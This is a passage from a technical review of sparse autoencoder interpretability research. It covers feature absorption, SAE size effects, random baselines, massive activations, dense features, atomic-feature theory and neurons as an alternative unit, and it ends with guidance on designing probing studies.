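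Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They probably underestimate it, because they count only cases where a single feature replaces the general feature and the general feature does not activate at all.

A miss on a new text therefore doesn't necessarily refute a label. Suppose the apology feature doesn't fire on "Forgive me, I forgot your birthday" because a feature for forgotten birthdays has absorbed that case. The label "apologies" is then wrong about when the feature fires, but the feature's decoder direction may still be the model's direction for apologies. In the eight-text design, such a feature could appear to depend on the word "sorry". Absorption may also contribute to the lower sensitivity of wider SAEs and to the misses on Serbian translations. But researchers shouldn't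 assume that it explains every miss. If they suspect absorption, they should identify the feature that fired instead and show by ablation that it carries the missing information. Even when absorption is the cause, someone using the apology feature to detect apologies will still have missed one.

### SAEs of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for a complete list of the model's basic features, which would let researchers settle on the SAE size that produced it. They found two obstacles.

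Small SAEs miss some of the information that larger ones capture. Researchers took features from an SAE for GPT-2 small with 1,536 features and inserted them, one at a time, into an SAE with 768. The inserted features tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction when their decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature already in it, so they supplied missing information. One of these features fires on "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

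Large SAEs, on the other hand, merge several concepts into one feature. Six features are enough to describe every combination of three colours and three shapes, with a blue square described as "blue" plus "square". An SAE with room for nine features can give each combination its own, so that only one is active at a time. To find such mergers, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with "E". Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so they may not fully describe many features. The study covered two models and no very large SAEs.

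Mergers affect how to interpret an interaction in the eight-text design. A feature that fires only when a text contains both "sorry" and an apology may be a merger like "blue square". The interaction would be real, but a smaller SAE might represent the same text with one feature for the word and another for the apology, so the interaction alone doesn't show that the model combines them.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

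In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAEs score when they can't learn properly. They set part of each SAE to random values and restricted or prevented changes to it during training. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on label accuracy (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing one fact about a city without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

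The baselines differ in how random they are. The one that comes closest overall lets each decoder column move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction $r$ stays at least 0.8. That leaves plenty of room to learn. If a useful direction $t$ is at right angles to $r$, training can turn the column into $0.8r+0.6t$, which has a similarity of 0.6 with $t$. Freezing the decoder completely lowered the share of variance explained from 0.85 to 0.58 and the score for editing facts to about 0.6.

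Probe inputs test the encoder. In both decoder baselines the encoder is still trained freely, so the baseline with a frozen random encoder is the most relevant to a probing study. Its labels scored much worse, but about 30% of its features still had labels with an accuracy above 0.7, so a high-scoring label is weak evidence that training has found anything.

The team also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a final judgment against SAEs.

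### Massive activations

Researchers often choose which features to study by ablating each one and keeping those whose removal damages the model's predictions most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that these features were the least reproducible in several models. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from different starting weights, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

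The cause is a small number of enormous values in the residual stream, which put most of the variance along one direction $v$. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are, so it has no preference between the many ways of building $v$. For any direction $u$ at right angles to $v$,

$$10v \;=\; 5\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{v+u}{\sqrt{2}} \;+\; 5\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{v-u}{\sqrt{2}}$$

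The choice of $u$ differs between SAEs with different starting weights. Ablating the first of these two features leaves $5v-5u$, and the uncancelled $u$ part disrupts the model. In four models, removing only the part of a feature outside $v$ reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. The feature's importance came from how the SAE divided $v$, so a label based on the feature's activating texts would explain little.

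An L1 penalty favours a single feature along $v$, since its activation is 10 while the pair's activations add up to 14.1. In GPT-2, adding a small penalty raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%. Removing $v$ before training and adding it back afterwards had a similar effect in other affected models. The Gemma 2 models didn't have the problem. But across all features, the share that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain a misleading ranking but not the general instability.

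### Features that fire on a large share of tokens

Dense features, which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, reflect something in the model's activations rather than being a product of SAE training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tested this by removing the directions these features span from Gemma 2 2B's activations and training a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect.

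Many dense features fit none of the three readings. Some track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Others affect the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. These lie in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits, but they change the length of the vector and therefore how much the final normalisation shrinks everything else. Ablating one pair lowered the entropy, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the normalisation fixed. The logit lens lists mostly meaningless tokens for dense features, though there are exceptions, including 21 near the output that promote or suppress tokens beginning with a particular letter.

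Pairs of features in the middle layers seem to change meaning from one text to the next. One pair tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, then healthcare and a press conference in another. Steering pushed the continuation towards whatever the feature had tracked in that text. When a language model compared the continuations with examples from other texts instead, the share it couldn't match rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. Probe inputs about one subject could therefore give such a feature a convincing label that fails on another. The researchers can't rule out that these features have a constant but very abstract meaning. They have explained fewer than half of all dense features.

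### A stress test on Llama 3.1

In January 2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reported an attempt to repeat Anthropic's results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One feature, labelled as mentions of coffee, worked well. It fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

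Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", also fired on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Both its activations and its effects show that it is a feature for the letters "coff". A feature labelled as references to drinks fired after "cup of" even when the next word was "poison", but not on "coffee" by itself. One labelled as mentions of climate change fired on 97% of tokens.

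Labels also did a poor job of distinguishing similar features. Layer 18 has five coffee features, and the researchers wrote a list of ten terms to fit each feature's label. The feature with the matching label responded more strongly than the other four on only two of the five lists.

The effect of steering depended on its strength. Steering with a tennis feature changed the favourite sport in the model's output from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. The paper shows one continuation per setting, so the soccer result may be due to chance. It also presents examples rather than a random sample of features, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Most of the failures are in the labels, and the researchers found them by varying the input. These failures don't show that the features themselves would disappear from another SAE.

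### The reply from atomic features

SAEs could disagree even if the model has one true set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start by assuming that the vector for any text $x$ is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set of $M$:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

They call these features atomic. They proved that if texts combine the features in enough ways, no other set of directions can describe every vector with fewer than $K$ at a time. A set with fewer than $M$ directions would need at least $2K$ at a time for some texts.

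A real SAE is probably much smaller than $M$, so a second theorem concerns which features it learns. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the $m$ most common. An SAE of size $m$ with suitable sparsity and a nearly optimal loss recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. As the SAE grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so it keeps the common features and adds rarer ones. Merging "sorry" with apologies, for example, saves a feature only while the two occur together. Texts that contain one without the other make the merger costly. The guarantee is weak, however. If $p_i$ falls in proportion to $1/i^2$, the number of features it covers grows only with the square root of $m$.

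Peng and colleagues tested the theory with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The median for principal components, the directions of greatest variance in the data, was 1% and the maximum was 15%.

The theory also predicts that a general feature lost as SAEs grow will return once they are large enough to represent both it and the related narrower features. The table tracks the best feature for inputs that begin with "a" and shows the share of each group on which it fired.

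| Features in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over, much as in absorption. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest, so the limit on active features may matter more than size. This is compatible with the finding that absorption rises with width, because the largest SAEs here also had the loosest limit. However, loosening this limit may make features less reliable under paraphrase, as Huang and colleagues found.

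This evidence all comes from two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search and comparison. They don't predict a next token, so the results provide no evidence about output-promoting features, and Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test. A recurring feature may track either a word or a concept. For example, "sorry" is common in English, so a feature for the word could appear in every SAE. Recurrence makes a feature a better candidate for probing but doesn't show what it means.

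### Neurons as the unit

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mean too many things. Goodfire, an interpretability company, now disputes this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the late layers of InceptionV1 had looked incoherent because of faults in its architecture, and that weak tools had made them look worse. In a network with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

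Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately, and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata explains many apparent extra meanings as extensions of the first, as when a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool had looked only at the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one meaning.

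In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero in each run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of what neurons contribute therefore comes from their strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. However, a small average increase in loss could hide a large one on rare kinds of text.

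AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Replacing the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. A model also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

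The 95% figure is the least informative, because random text contains few near misses. Predicting the activation at each token is harder, and the written texts show that the descriptions work beyond the corpus. But this kind of test favours narrow descriptions.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that all such results depend on the texts used to produce them. It asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used and suggests harder ones, including jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post reports no experiments, but the BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed from one corpus to the next give the objection some support.

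### What would change a probing study's conclusions

The dispute over neurons is mostly about which unit to probe. A neuron also has an activation at every token, so a researcher could measure its activations on the eight apology texts and calculate the same effects. Even if neurons prove to be the better unit, a well-tested label for an SAE feature will still correctly describe when that feature fires.

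The disputes over size and starting weights matter more if the researcher wants to conclude something about the model, such as that it represents apologies separately from the word "sorry". In that case it helps to repeat the probing on SAEs of other sizes and with other starting weights. If the closest match to the apology feature shows the same effects in each SAE, the conclusion no longer depends on one training run.

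Absorption can change the label a researcher gives a feature, because a zero activation may mean either that the concept is absent or that another feature has absorbed it. Massive activations can undermine a study that chose its features by ablation. Adding more texts of the same kind doesn't fix either problem, but a researcher can check for absorption by looking at which other features fire, and for massive activations by measuring how closely the chosen feature aligns with the dominant direction.

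Random baselines could undermine feature interpretations more broadly. Korznikov and colleagues tested labels against random texts rather than near misses, so it remains unclear whether features with a frozen random encoder would also pass a test that separates words from meanings. Running the eight texts through such an SAE would be an easy control. If many of its features showed an effect of apology as clean as the trained feature's, the trained feature's effect would no longer be evidence that training had found a concept.

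The dataset objection applies to any unit a researcher probes. If a jailbreak activated a feature or neuron labeled "apology" without containing an apology, it would show that the label is incomplete.
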